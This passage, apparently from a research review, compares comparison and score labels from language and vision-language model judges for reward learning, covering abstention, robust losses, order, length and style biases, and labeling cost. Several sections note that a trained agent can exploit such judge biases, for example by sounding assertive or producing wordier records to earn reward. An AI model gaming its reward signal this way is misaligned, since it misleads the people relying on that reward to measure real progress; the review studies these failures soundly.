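Many pairs can end up without a usable label. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, trained an agent to control traffic lights using labels from GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that read text descriptions of the traffic. In each run, GPT-4.1-nano answered "not sure or no difference" for 44% of about 20,000 pairs, and they discarded those pairs. Their selection method may have raised that share, because it picked pairs on which three reward models disagreed most, and such pairs are probably often close calls for the labeler too.

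To avoid questions that the labeler won't answer, *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on earlier answers to predict, from features of the two image sequences, how likely the labeler is to choose a side. It multiplies this probability by an estimate of how much the reward model would learn from the pair, and favors pairs with a high product. It also spreads its questions over different kinds of pairs, because otherwise many of the top-ranked pairs would be near-duplicates.

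Wu and colleagues also changed the prompt. They found that with Wang and colleagues' prompt, the labeler tended to favor one position and sometimes attributed a detail of one image to the other. Their new prompt has the labeler analyze each sequence alone before comparing them, and encourages it to abstain when the evidence is weak. They say this made learning possible where the original prompt failed.

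The whole system averaged 88.9% success on six MetaWorld tasks, about 23 percentage points ahead of the strongest baseline, the method of Wang and colleagues. Better labels explain only part of the lead, because the system also starts the agent on a reward function written by the vision-language model and mixes in random exploration.

All of this assumes that the labeler can identify the pairs it can't judge. Ovis2 abstained on at most 1% of pairs in each MetaWorld task, including the two tasks on which Müller and Kudenko found it no better than chance. Qwen3-VL, which was more accurate on the tasks it labeled, abstained on 6% to 7% of pairs. A low abstention rate can therefore mean either that the labeler is accurate or that it labels pairs it can't judge.

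### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Another approach keeps every label and changes the loss, as Luu and colleagues did for ratings when they replaced the cross-entropy with the mean absolute error. For comparisons, the arithmetic is simple. If P is the predicted probability that the better segment wins and 30% of the labels are wrong, the expected loss is

2 × [0.7 × (1 − P) + 0.3 × P] = 1.4 − 0.8P.

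The mean absolute error is smallest at P = 1, as it would be with perfect labels, while the cross-entropy is smallest at P = 0.7. So the mean absolute error undoes the shrinking of the gap, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. If most are wrong, it drives P to 0 and makes the reversed gap larger.

The drawback is that the predictions no longer reflect the labeler's error rate. A pair that the labeler orders correctly 55% of the time gets the same prediction as one it orders correctly 95% of the time. When the labeler is split evenly, the loss is 1 for every value of P, so training does not change the gap.

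Müller and Kudenko tried both losses with comparisons on four MetaWorld tasks and found no difference between them. They suggest this is because Ovis2 was biased towards the second image, whereas the robust loss assumes arbitrary noise. They also note that shrunken gaps did little harm in their method, where the labels only guide exploration.

Label smoothing assumes that a fixed share of labels is wrong, so it requires an estimate of that share. Luu and colleagues suspect that label smoothing failed for them because the share is hard to estimate for a vision-language model, particularly with several rating classes. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on comparisons and relies on dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to make the network less able to memorize individual wrong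 labels.

### Rewarding the change in score

When a labeler picks each state in a pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry loss pulls their scores together. Lin and colleagues use this by rewarding the agent with the new state's score minus the previous state's score, rather than the new state's score alone. A step then earns a reward near zero if the labeler doesn't consistently prefer the state before or after it.

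Suppose three squares lead toward a key. The labeler prefers the second square to the first 90% of the time, and chooses the second and third equally often when comparing them. The fitted scores are 0, 2.2 and 2.2. If the reward is the score itself, the agent gets 2.2 for every step it waits on the second square. If the reward is the change in score, the agent gets 2.2 for moving from the first square to the second, −2.2 for moving back, and nothing for waiting or moving on to the third.

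Taking the difference between scores also cancels the additive constant that comparisons leave undetermined, which may be why the method needed less tuning. Lin and colleagues trained agents in the one-door world on scores fitted to correct labels, and tried subtracting various fixed penalties per step. Many of the penalties kept the agent from learning when the reward was the score itself, but the choice of penalty mattered much less when the reward was the difference.

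They trained five agents per method in the three grid worlds and on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole, reaching with an arm and hopping on one leg. In the grid worlds, using the difference as the reward worked best with correct labels and with labels from GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B. With a single answer per pair from Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, neither reward worked in the worlds with doors. An agent can't learn from rewards near zero, even though they don't mislead it.

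On the control tasks, the difference did about as well as the direct reward or slightly better when the labeler was strong. With Mixtral and Llama-3 8B, the direct reward did better. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the prompt used for the hopping robot, which asked the labeler to compare the robot's speed in two consecutive states. They think the weaker models encouraged the robot to go faster and faster when it only needed to move forward without falling.

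Another possible reason is that if the score measures speed, the difference measures acceleration. A robot hopping at a steady speed then gets no reward from the difference, whereas it gets the direct reward at every step. The difference seems better suited to tasks with a destination than to tasks that consist of sustaining an activity. This can't be the whole explanation, since the difference did slightly better on the hopping task with GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B.

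In Lin and colleagues' method, the labels are the only source of reward, so a systematic error can still change which behavior is best. Müller and Kudenko keep the sparse reward for success and add potential shaping, using the fitted score as each state's potential. They map the score into the range from 0 to 0.9 to keep it below the success reward of 1. Potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, so wrong labels can slow learning but can't make a wrong behavior optimal.

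In experiments with five runs per method, this led to faster learning than the sparse reward on all five main tasks. It also beat the environment's own dense reward on the button-pressing task, though its labels there were only 59% accurate. It helped slightly on the drawer-opening and door-opening tasks, where Ovis2's labels were no better than chance.

Müller and Kudenko also replaced the labeler with correct labels and flipped a fixed share of them at random, running 20 agents per setting on the door task. Learning was clearly faster once at least 60% of the labels were right. Agents with mostly wrong labels started slower than agents with only the sparse reward, but overtook them later. Even labels that were always wrong had this effect, perhaps because any shaping makes the agent explore more. Because the flips were random, the test doesn't cover a labeler that is right on most states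 and consistently wrong on a few.

The shaping guarantee requires a reliable signal of success. A simulator provides one automatically, but on a real robot someone has to build a detector. If the labeler is the only way to recognize success, as with a backflip, the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Errors in scores

With scores, squared-error regression fits the average, so if a half-open drawer gets 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 at different times, the model learns 0.4. Random errors therefore don't shrink the gaps between segments, except near the ends of the scale, where errors can go only one way. For example, if one score in ten is a random number between 0 and 1, a fully open drawer averages 0.95 instead of 1, and a shut one averages 0.05 instead of 0.

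If repeated scores for a segment have a standard deviation of 0.1, and two segments' true scores differ by 0.1, comparing one score from each still puts them in the wrong order 24% of the time. Averaging three scores per segment reduces this to 11%.

Other problems don't average out so easily:

- **Coarse steps.** If the labeler only ever answers in tenths, 0.42 and 0.44 both become 0.4, however often one asks.
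- **Inconsistent scales.** If the labeler is always stricter about one image than about another, repeating the questions doesn't help.
- **Drift.** If the labeler's standard rises or falls over a training run, for example because the provider updates the model, segments from different periods are no longer comparable. A comparison puts both segments under the same standard.

Most of the remedies carry over to scores, with some changes.

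| Remedy | With scores |
|---|---|
| Repeated questions | Average the answers instead of taking a vote |
| Averaging over answer probabilities | Works, and also recovers values between coarse steps |
| Discarding abstentions | Works if the prompt allows "unsure" |
| Mean absolute error | Helped with ratings; with open scores, it fits the median |
| Rewarding the change in score | Possible, but sensitive to noise |

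Fitting the median protects against a few outliers, but it could worsen the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw on the drawer task, because the median is 0 when most scores are 0.

If opening the drawer takes 100 steps, the true score rises by only about 0.01 per step. When two separate scores each scatter by 0.1, the difference between them scatters by 0.14, or 14 times the true change. A reward model removes much of this noise because it gives neighboring states similar predictions, so their errors largely cancel. An agent that received the labeler's raw scores would get all of the noise.

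## Are comparisons or scores more distorted by order, length and style?

Comparisons seem more prone than scores to biases of order, length and style, because the labeler sees a second option that can distract it. Averaging repeated labels cannot correct these biases if the labeler consistently favors a certain position, the longer option or a more confident tone. Most of the evidence comes from language models judging written answers, but a few studies cover images, videos and robot trajectories.

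### Two options in one prompt

A comparison prompt must put one option first, and a language model's answer can depend on which one. Suppose the model's log-odds of choosing an option (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other option's) equal the quality gap plus a fixed bonus for coming first. Suppose also that option A is better than option B by 0.5 and that the bonus is 1.

- With A first, the log-odds for A are 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and the labeler chooses A with probability 0.82.
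- With B first, the log-odds for A are 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the probability falls to 0.38.

Averaging the two log-odds cancels the bonus and recovers the gap of 0.5. A labeler that reports only its more likely choice would pick A in one order and B in the other. The same would happen for every pair whose gap is smaller than the bonus, so position bias should distort close pairs most. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports this pattern for judges of written answers.

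To measure order bias, researchers show a judge each pair in both orders and count how often its preferred option changes. This never happens with a judge that ignores order, always happens with one that picks the same position every time, and happens on about half the pairs with one that guesses at random. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted these changes for judges of written answers on two benchmarks, before and after training them to judge. *AesRM* (2026) reports the share of pairs that changed for UniRM, a reward model that compared generated videos, and *Event2Reward* reports it for a reward model trained on robot attempts.

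| Judge | Options | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, untrained as a judge | Written answers | 44.1% and 37.4% |
| J1 70B, trained as a judge | Written answers | 21.9% and 20.6% |
| UniRM | Generated videos | 29.9% and 10.4% |
| The *Event2Reward* model | A successful and a failed robot attempt | 7.2% |

UniRM's two figures come from two benchmarks, so the rate depends on the pairs as well as on the judge. The robot pairs were probably easy to judge, since in each pair one attempt had succeeded and the other had failed.

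Accuracy measured in a single order can be misleading. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a reward model called RRM-7B on pairs of written answers. It scored 75.8 in the benchmark's original order and 29.6 with every pair reversed, an average of 52.7, which is about what guessing would give. Similar accuracy in both orders doesn't rule out bias either. On the paper's first benchmark, Llama-3.1 8B was 54.7% accurate in one order and 54.1% in the other, yet it changed its verdict on 44.1% of pairs when the order was reversed. A judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time in either order if the better answer comes first in half the pairs.

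Order bias also affects choices between images, which matters for robot labelers. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen vision-language model chose the best of several generated images for each of 300 prompts. It picked the first image 44.8% of the time, when an even spread would have been 27.8%, and its choice changed with the order of the images on 54.0% of prompts. Replacing the letters A, B, C and D with arbitrary two-character codes made the bias slightly worse, so the letters were not the cause.

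### What swapping fixes

Asking the model to judge each pair in both orders shows which verdicts depend on position. The researcher can then discard those pairs, record them as ties, or average the probabilities from the two orders. On the robot pairs, checking both orders would have caught almost every error. The *Event2Reward* model was wrong on 7.4% of pairs when the successful attempt came first and on 0.7% when it came second. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 7.2% of pairs, so fewer than 1% can have been wrong in both orders.

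With weaker judges, discarding answers that change when the order is swapped removes a lot of data. The Qwen judge gave the same answer in every order on only 46.0% of prompts. Its advantage over a random choice was 0.123 on those prompts, compared with 0.047 on all prompts. The remaining labels were better, but they probably came mostly from the easier prompts.

Randomizing the order and asking once takes less compute than asking in both orders, but it leaves the order error in each label. Neither method removes a preference for a feature of the option itself, such as its length or style.

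Language is one such feature. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer to an exam question, one in English and the other in another language. They averaged over both orders for all but one judge, and most judges still favored the English answer when the question was in English. The judge's familiarity with the text explained only part of this preference. Earlier studies that Zhou and colleagues cite found that judges also give lower scores to answers in less widely used languages.

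### Rubrics also have an order

Order could also affect a judge that scores one answer at a time, because its prompt often lists the possible scores with a description of each. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treated this list as a multiple-choice question. They presented a five-point rubric in ten orders, with each score appearing twice in each place. A judge with no preference for position would pick each place 20% of the time.

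Five of the six judges showed a clear position bias, though in different directions. When scoring summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while Gemma-3-27B picked the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-120B picked each position close to 20% of the time. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

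Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, but adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, cut the bias by about a third. Averaging over different orders worked best. Averaging over ten orders improved agreement with human scores, and three orders gave 70% of that improvement. Asking ten times in the same order gave only 8%.

Xu and colleagues also found that the top-ranked of four answers changed on 15% to 41% of prompts when they averaged scores over ten orders instead of using one. Ties may explain part of this. Repeating a question in the same order gave nearly identical whole-number scores, so several answers could tie for first place until averaging separated them. Ties would also explain why the winner changed on 21% to 38% of prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias.

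They didn't test trajectories, but rating prompts for robots also list classes such as bad, average and good. For five of the six judges, the bias was smallest with three or five options and largest with two or nine. Three classes therefore look safer than two on this measure, although Luu and colleagues got their best agent for the sweeping task with two classes.

### Longer answers

Verbosity bias is hard to measure because longer answers are often better. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) first had GPT-4 compare answers that a single model had written to three creative writing prompts. They showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and counted contradictory choices as draws. When one answer was much longer, GPT-4 almost always chose it. They note that this doesn't prove bias, since the longer answers may have been more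 helpful.

Saito and colleagues then compared GPT-4 with people on a public dataset of conversations. People also tended to prefer longer answers. GPT-4 often agreed with them when they chose the longer answer, but much less often when they chose the shorter one. The paper's measure of this difference is 0 when a judge agrees with people equally often in both cases. It was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

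Later studies found large differences between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five correctly chose the longer one 88% to 100% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o marked answers down for added filler, while the other judges tended to reward length regardless of content.

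Length bias also affects judgments of speech. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that when people had rated two spoken answers equal, every audio model it tested preferred the longer one. This barely changed the ranking of the systems that produced the answers, because only about a fifth of the pairs were ties and no system gained much from them. The bias could matter more in training, because an agent can learn to produce whatever earns the reward.

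Length can distort scores more than comparisons. Saito and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 favored short summaries when judging faithfulness and coverage, but the effect was strong only when GPT-4 graded one summary at a time.

### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

Tripathi and colleagues tested comparisons and scores on the same material. Their judges were four open models, a small and a large one from each of the Llama and Qwen families. For comparisons, the judge could answer A, B or tie, and the researchers combined its probabilities from both orders. For scores, the judge rated one answer from 1 to 7, and they describe averaging the seven scores weighted by their probabilities.

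They ran three tests:

- **Changed preferences.** They recorded which of two answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversations, each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts and any mistakes alone. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, they counted a flip.
- **Equal answers.** They wrote 400 prompts with three formatting rules each, such as "use bullet points", which a program could check. A judge told to consider only these rules compared an answer that followed all three with a restyled version that also followed them. The correct verdict was a tie.
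- **Unequal answers.** They compared an answer that followed every rule with one that broke one, two or three of them, and then made the worse answer more assertive.

The table gives the results of the first two tests, with flips averaged over the three kinds of rewriting.

| Judge | Flips, comparisons | Flips, scores | Ties on equal answers, comparisons | Ties on equal answers, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
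| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

Overall, about 35% of comparisons flipped, compared with 9% of scores, and larger judges did no better than small ones. In the third test, both formats usually identified the better answer when neither answer had been restyled. Restyling the worse answer to sound more assertive made comparisons much less accurate, especially when that answer broke only one or two rules. Scores stayed about as accurate as before.

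Tripathi and colleagues also tried to manipulate a leaderboard by making the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. These models rose considerably in rankings based on comparisons and much less in rankings based on scores.

### Do scores flip less because they distinguish less?

A coarse scoring scale can hide a judge's bias. Suppose a judge's underlying scores for two answers are 5.3 and 5.0, and an assertive rewrite adds 0.4 to the second. In a comparison, the preference flips because the second answer now wins by 5.4 to 5.3. If the judge reports whole numbers, both answers get a 5 before and after the rewrite, so nothing flips even though the bias is the same.

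If the 9% is a share of all pairs, including those with tied scores, the flip rate must be higher among the pairs that the scores separated. For that rate to reach 35%, the scores would have to tie on about three quarters of the MT-Bench pairs. Tripathi and colleagues report ties only for the equal answers, where ties are correct, but other studies have found tie rates well below three quarters on ordinary pairs of answers. The untrained Llama-3.1 8B of Whitehouse and colleagues gave tied scores on 25% to 27% of pairs, and Wang, Zhang and Choi found 35% for the same model. At those rates, the scores would flip on only 12% to 14% of the pairs they separated.

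Coarseness alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but it could explain a good part of it. A coarse scale separates mainly the pairs with wide gaps, which are the hardest to flip. Close pairs tend to flip in a comparison and tie in a score. A tie is a usable label for a reward model trained on scores, because it means the two rewards should be equal, but it gives no information to an algorithm that learns from the order of a group.

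The tie rates also depend on how Tripathi and colleagues counted ties. They counted a comparison as a tie only if the combined answer was "tie". Comparisons would probably have tied more often under the rule Saito and colleagues used, which counts contradictory verdicts in the two orders as a draw. For scores, Tripathi and colleagues counted only identical scores as ties. Probability-weighted averages are almost never identical, so the 85% to 93% tie rates must come from rounded or whole-number scores, the coarsest version of the format.

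It is also unclear whether the styles themselves caused the flips. Assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites flipped the comparisons at almost the same rate (35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%), which is unlikely to be chance given how different the styles are. Perhaps any rewrite by a strong model makes a weak answer read better, or perhaps about a third of the pairs were so close that any change would flip them. A neutral paraphrase would have been a useful control.

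The unequal answers are the best evidence for scores, because the judge had to score them differently to be right. But a broken formatting rule is easy to spot when the judge has a list of rules to check, so the result is weaker evidence about differences that only show up side by side.

### Judges trained in both formats

In a second test, Whitehouse and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train comparison judges and score judges on the same 22,000 pairs of answers, where the better answer in each pair was known. The comparison judges were rewarded for choosing the better answer. The score judges graded each answer separately from 0 to 10 and were rewarded if the better answer got the higher score, so their training didn't require correct scores.

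They conclude that score judges are more accurate after accounting for the effect of order. Their measure counts a comparison as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, while a score judge has to be right only once. Random guessing would therefore get a comparison judge 25% and a score judge 50%, assuming no ties. A fairer calculation gives half credit to each verdict that changes with the order and to each tie, as if a coin decided them. For comparisons, this equals the average accuracy over the two orders. The table shows both calculations for the trained judges and for untrained Llama-3.1 8B.

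| Judge and benchmark | Comparisons, right in both orders | Scores, right | Comparisons, half credit | Scores, half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, PPE Correctness | 30.2% | 42.9% | 54.4% | 55.5% |
| J1 8B, PPE Correctness | 39.1% | 53.8% | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| J1 70B, PPE Correctness | 61.2% | 65.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, JudgeBench | 32.3% | 46.3% | 54.9% | 59.8% |
| J1 8B, JudgeBench | 42.0% | 57.7% | 57.3% | 61.7% |
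| J1 70B, JudgeBench | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.8% | 68.3% |

With half credit, the large advantage of scores mostly disappears. The two formats perform about equally well on PPE Correctness, which has 12,700 pairs. On JudgeBench, scores do better with the smaller models and comparisons do better with the larger one, but JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence.

Comparisons look slightly better than scores if the researcher discards doubtful pairs. On PPE Correctness, the 70B comparison judge gave the same verdict in both orders on about 78% of pairs and was right on 78% of those. The score judge gave the two responses different scores on 86% of pairs and was right on 75% of those.

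Training reduced both problems. Ties on PPE Correctness fell from 25.1% for the untrained 8B score judge to 9.4% after training. Rewarding the 8B comparison judge only when it was right in both orders reduced the share of verdicts that changed with the order from 36.8% to 28.7%. Sampling several answers helped further in both formats. These judges learned from written answers to questions, and a general-purpose model that is only prompted about a robot gets none of these benefits.

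### Analyzing each answer before comparing

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found that comparisons were more accurate than scores on ordinary pairs of written answers. Scores were more accurate on adversarial pairs, where the worse answer looks polished but doesn't follow the instruction.

The explanations that judges wrote before deciding suggest why. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations from comparisons that ended in the wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaw in the worse answer but chose that answer anyway, so the error came in the final choice.

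The proposed remedy, PrePair, has the judge analyze each answer in a separate call, without seeing the other. A final call then shows the judge both answers with both analyses and asks for a verdict. The table gives accuracy for four judges. Coarse scores can't explain why comparisons are more accurate on the ordinary pairs, because those pairs come from a set without ties and the scores are probability-weighted averages.

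| Judge | Ordinary: comparisons | Ordinary: scores | Adversarial: comparisons | Adversarial: scores | Adversarial: PrePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 88% | 76% | 36% | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 92% | 68% | 78% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 89% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 90% | 86% | 88% | 86% |

PrePair removed most of the disadvantage of comparisons on adversarial pairs for the weaker judges. GPT-4o had little disadvantage to begin with. On MT-Bench, PrePair barely changed the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and lowered that of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 by about three points each. Asking for an explanation the usual way, with both answers in view, did not help on the adversarial pairs and made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse.

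Jeong and colleagues also tried having the judge write two separate analyses in a single call, with both answers in the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 38% on adversarial pairs this way, compared with 54% with separate calls. GPT-4o did equally well either way.

Reinforcement learning can turn ordinary pairs into adversarial ones, because the agent produces more of whatever earned a reward, including features that only look good. Results on ordinary pairs may therefore apply better to early training than to late training.

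### What is known for trajectories

Some robot labelers already use similar precautions. Wu and colleagues' prompt has the labeler analyze each image sequence alone before comparing them. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) uses a vision-language model to compare two robot videos, tells it to analyze the second video before the first, and combines the answers from both orders. It allows a tie only when both videos show the same level of task completion. Because both videos are in one prompt, its method resembles the version of PrePair that takes less compute, which helped weak judges less.

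The most direct test of order swapping on trajectories comes from Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*. They converted segments of MetaWorld trajectories into lists of coordinates, had GPT-4o mini choose the better of two, and checked its choices against scripted labels. In ordinary training, its choices were right 58.2% of the time on average, and the agent learned little.

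Tu and colleagues blame the pairs, most of which showed two failed attempts. In one example, the hand moved too high in one segment and to the back left in the other, and neither attempt came near pressing the button. A person would also struggle to choose between them, while the scripted labeler just compares the segments' total rewards.

They then asked about every pair a second time in the opposite order and discarded contradictory answers. Accuracy rose to 64.8%, and the agent improved but still failed to complete the task. If each answer is right 58.2% of the time and the errors in the two orders are independent, both answers would be right for 33.9% of pairs and both wrong for 17.5%. About half the pairs would be discarded, and the remaining labels would be 66% accurate, close to the measured 64.8%. Position bias strong enough to decide some pairs entirely would also give a gain of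 this size, so the result doesn't show how much of the error came from order.

They also tried counting the contradictory pairs as ties, with half a vote for each side, but this gave worse results than discarding them. A contradiction therefore seems closer to an abstention than to a tie.

The largest gain came from giving the reward model easier pairs. After each valid comparison, GPT-4o mini wrote an imagined trajectory that started from the winner's initial state but came closer to the goal. The computer checked its format and stored it as better than the winner, without asking for a judgment. The imagined trajectory doesn't have to be physically possible, since the agent never copies it. Label accuracy rose to 72.3%, probably in part because the better agent also produced pairs that were easier to judge. Tu and colleagues report success rates comparable to or better than those of agents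 trained on scripted labels.

A comparison that is almost unaffected by order may still not give a useful reward. The *Event2Reward* model was highly accurate at choosing between successful and failed attempts. But agents had a mean score of 19.4% over training when their reward came from a model trained on such comparisons and progress labels. The mean was 36.7% when the reward model was trained on progress labels and comparisons of moments within one attempt.

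For trajectories, length can mean several things, and the studies of written answers don't show which of them would sway a labeler.

- **Longer segments.** Most preference methods compare segments of equal length, as Tu and colleagues do, which removes this bias by design. Where attempts can end early, it could be serious. Suppose a labeler prefers a 50-step segment to an equally good 40-step one 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a gap of 1, or 0.1 for each extra step. In the drawer example, a bonus of 0.01 per step was enough to make leaving the drawer shut the best policy. A score that rises with length would have the same effect.
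- **More steps of work.** A tool-using agent can search ten times where two searches would do. A labeler may take the longer record for thoroughness, as judges of written answers do with longer text. An instruction to penalize wasteful searching, like the one Zhang and colleagues gave their ranking judge, may counter this.
- **Wordier descriptions.** When a labeler reads about states in words, some states take more words to describe. If every description follows one template, such as a list of coordinates, the effect is small. If a model writes a free description of each image, a cluttered table gets a longer text than an empty one, and a labeler that prefers longer text would reward the agent for making a mess.

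Assertiveness and flattery can't affect labels based on images of a robot arm, but they can affect labels for tool-using agents, because the judge reads text the agent has written. Showing the judge more of the agent's process, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ranking judge, lets it evaluate more but also gives the agent more text in which to sound convincing.

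## What does each format cost per useful label?

Showing a judge more of each trajectory also costs more, because companies that run large models charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Images count as tokens too. Tokens the model writes cost several times as much as tokens it reads. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it charged $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written. The examples below use those rates. Rates change often, but the ratios between formats change much less.

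### What one question consumes

Wang and colleagues' two-step prompt takes two model calls per label. The first includes two images for a comparison or one for a score. The second includes no images, so a cheaper model without vision could handle it.

Suppose an image takes 300 tokens and an analysis 200, and leave out the short fixed questions. The costs per label are then:

| Question | Images read | Tokens of analysis | Cost |
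|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 200 | 0.26 cents |
| Comparison, analysis of the same length | 2 | 200 | 0.32 cents |
| Comparison, analysis twice as long | 2 | 400 | 0.52 cents |
| The same comparison in both orders | 4 | 800 | 1.04 cents |

Luu and colleagues note that a comparison may double the output as well as the input. In this example, a comparison costs twice as much as a score only if the written analysis also doubles in length, because the analysis costs more than the images. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer, and providers charge for that reasoning as output.

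In ALFRED's household tasks, a comparison took roughly twice as much output as a rating, because the prompts asked for one line of analysis per step and a comparison covered two segments. With 12-step segments, the rating labeler read about one image per label, while a comparison would need 26.

### A hundred segments

When segments are long, most of the labeling cost comes from reading them. To score 100 segments of L tokens each, a labeler answers 100 questions and reads 100L tokens. The segments form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, so comparing every pair requires reading 9,900L tokens, or 19,800L if each pair is shown in both orders. With those 19,800L tokens, the labeler could instead score every segment 198 times.

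Sorting needs far fewer comparisons. A hundred segments can be ordered in 100! ways, and in the worst case a yes-or-no answer rules out no more than half of the orders that remain. The base-2 logarithm of 100! is about 524.8, so no method can guarantee the full order with fewer than 525 comparisons. Inserting each segment into a sorted list by repeated halving, as in the ranked lists described earlier, takes at most 573 comparisons.

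| Method | Questions | Tokens read | Cost of reading if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each segment once | 100 | 100L | $0.20 |
| Compare each segment with six others | 300 | 600L | $1.20 |
| Sort, theoretical minimum | 525 | 1,050L | $2.10 |
| Sort by insertion, at most | 573 | 1,146L | $2.29 |
| Compare all pairs, one order | 4,950 | 9,900L | $19.80 |
| Compare all pairs, both orders | 9,900 | 19,800L | $39.60 |

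The sorting figures assume that the labeler never makes mistakes. The last segments added to the list need up to seven answers each. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of being right, all seven are right only 48% of the time.

A reward model doesn't need a complete order, so it can learn from a sample of pairs. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) worked out which samples are good by treating the items as a network, with a line between every two items that the labeler compares. With d items and n comparisons in total, the squared error summed over all items shrinks in proportion to d²/n if the labeler compares all pairs. It shrinks at the same rate if the labeler compares each item with only a few others, provided that the network is well connected.

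A chain, in which each item is compared only with its neighbors, is much worse. Its worst-case error is at least proportional to d³/n, so with 100 items it could be 100 times larger, up to a constant factor. Shah and colleagues assigned 140 online workers to five comparison networks on three estimation tasks, and the chain generally gave the worst estimates and the full set of pairs the best. One of the sequential methods for robot control forms such a chain by comparing each new segment with the most recent one, which is a reason for caution when the labeler is noisy.

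For the same number of comparisons, comparing every response with one reference is as good as comparing all pairs, up to a constant factor. Zhang and colleagues got weaker results with a single reference, but for a group of eight their scheme used only a quarter as many comparisons as all pairs would need, so their results don't contradict this.

### How much one answer tells the learner

In information theory, the answer to a question with two equally likely answers carries one bit of information. A comparison without ties can carry at most one bit, a rating with three classes at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and a score with ten possible values at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits.

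Errors quickly reduce the information in each label. If a comparison is right with probability p and its errors are random, it carries 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

| Answers that are right | Bits per comparison | Comparisons needed per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 2 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8 |
| 58.2% | 0.02 | 51 |

The last row shows the accuracy that Tu and colleagues measured for GPT-4o mini in ordinary training. At that accuracy, asking about easier pairs works much better than paying for more labels.

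Errors also reduce the information in ratings. Luu and colleagues had Gemini rate expert demonstrations ten times and checked the "bad" and "good" ratings against whether the task was complete. The ratings were right 90% of the time for sweeping the cube, 67% for soccer and 65% for the drawer. If complete and incomplete states were equally common, a "bad" or "good" rating would carry 0.53 bits of information for the cube and 0.07 for the drawer.

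The learner also gains little information from a predictable answer. Of the 100 images from early training, 95 show a shut drawer and five show a half-open one. Assuming a perfect labeler, a score carries 0.29 bits on average. A random pair shows one shut and one half-open drawer only 9.6% of the time, and otherwise the right answer is "no difference".

| Request | Bits per question | Bits per image read |
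|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Comparison, ties kept | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Comparison, ties discarded | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Comparisons are no worse than scores here if the algorithm keeps ties, but if it discards them, comparisons give about a sixth as much information per image. Discarding abstentions, where the labeler can't decide, loses less because they contain little information about the segments, but each one costs as much as any other answer. Zhao and colleagues' traffic labeler gave no usable label for 44% of pairs, so each usable label cost 1.8 times as much as a question.

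Bits measure how much the answers narrow down the possibilities, but not whether the reward model can use that information. Wang and colleagues' score baseline probably received more bits per image than the comparison method did, but it still learned nothing about the drawer.

### When comparisons win despite carrying less

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) asked how much less noisy comparisons must be than scores to make up for carrying less information. In their model, every item has a true quality. A score is that quality plus a random error with variance s². For a comparison, the labeler perceives the difference between two items' qualities plus a random error with variance c², and reports only which item seems better. This is the Thurstone model of comparisons, which resembles the Bradley-Terry model but uses normally distributed errors.

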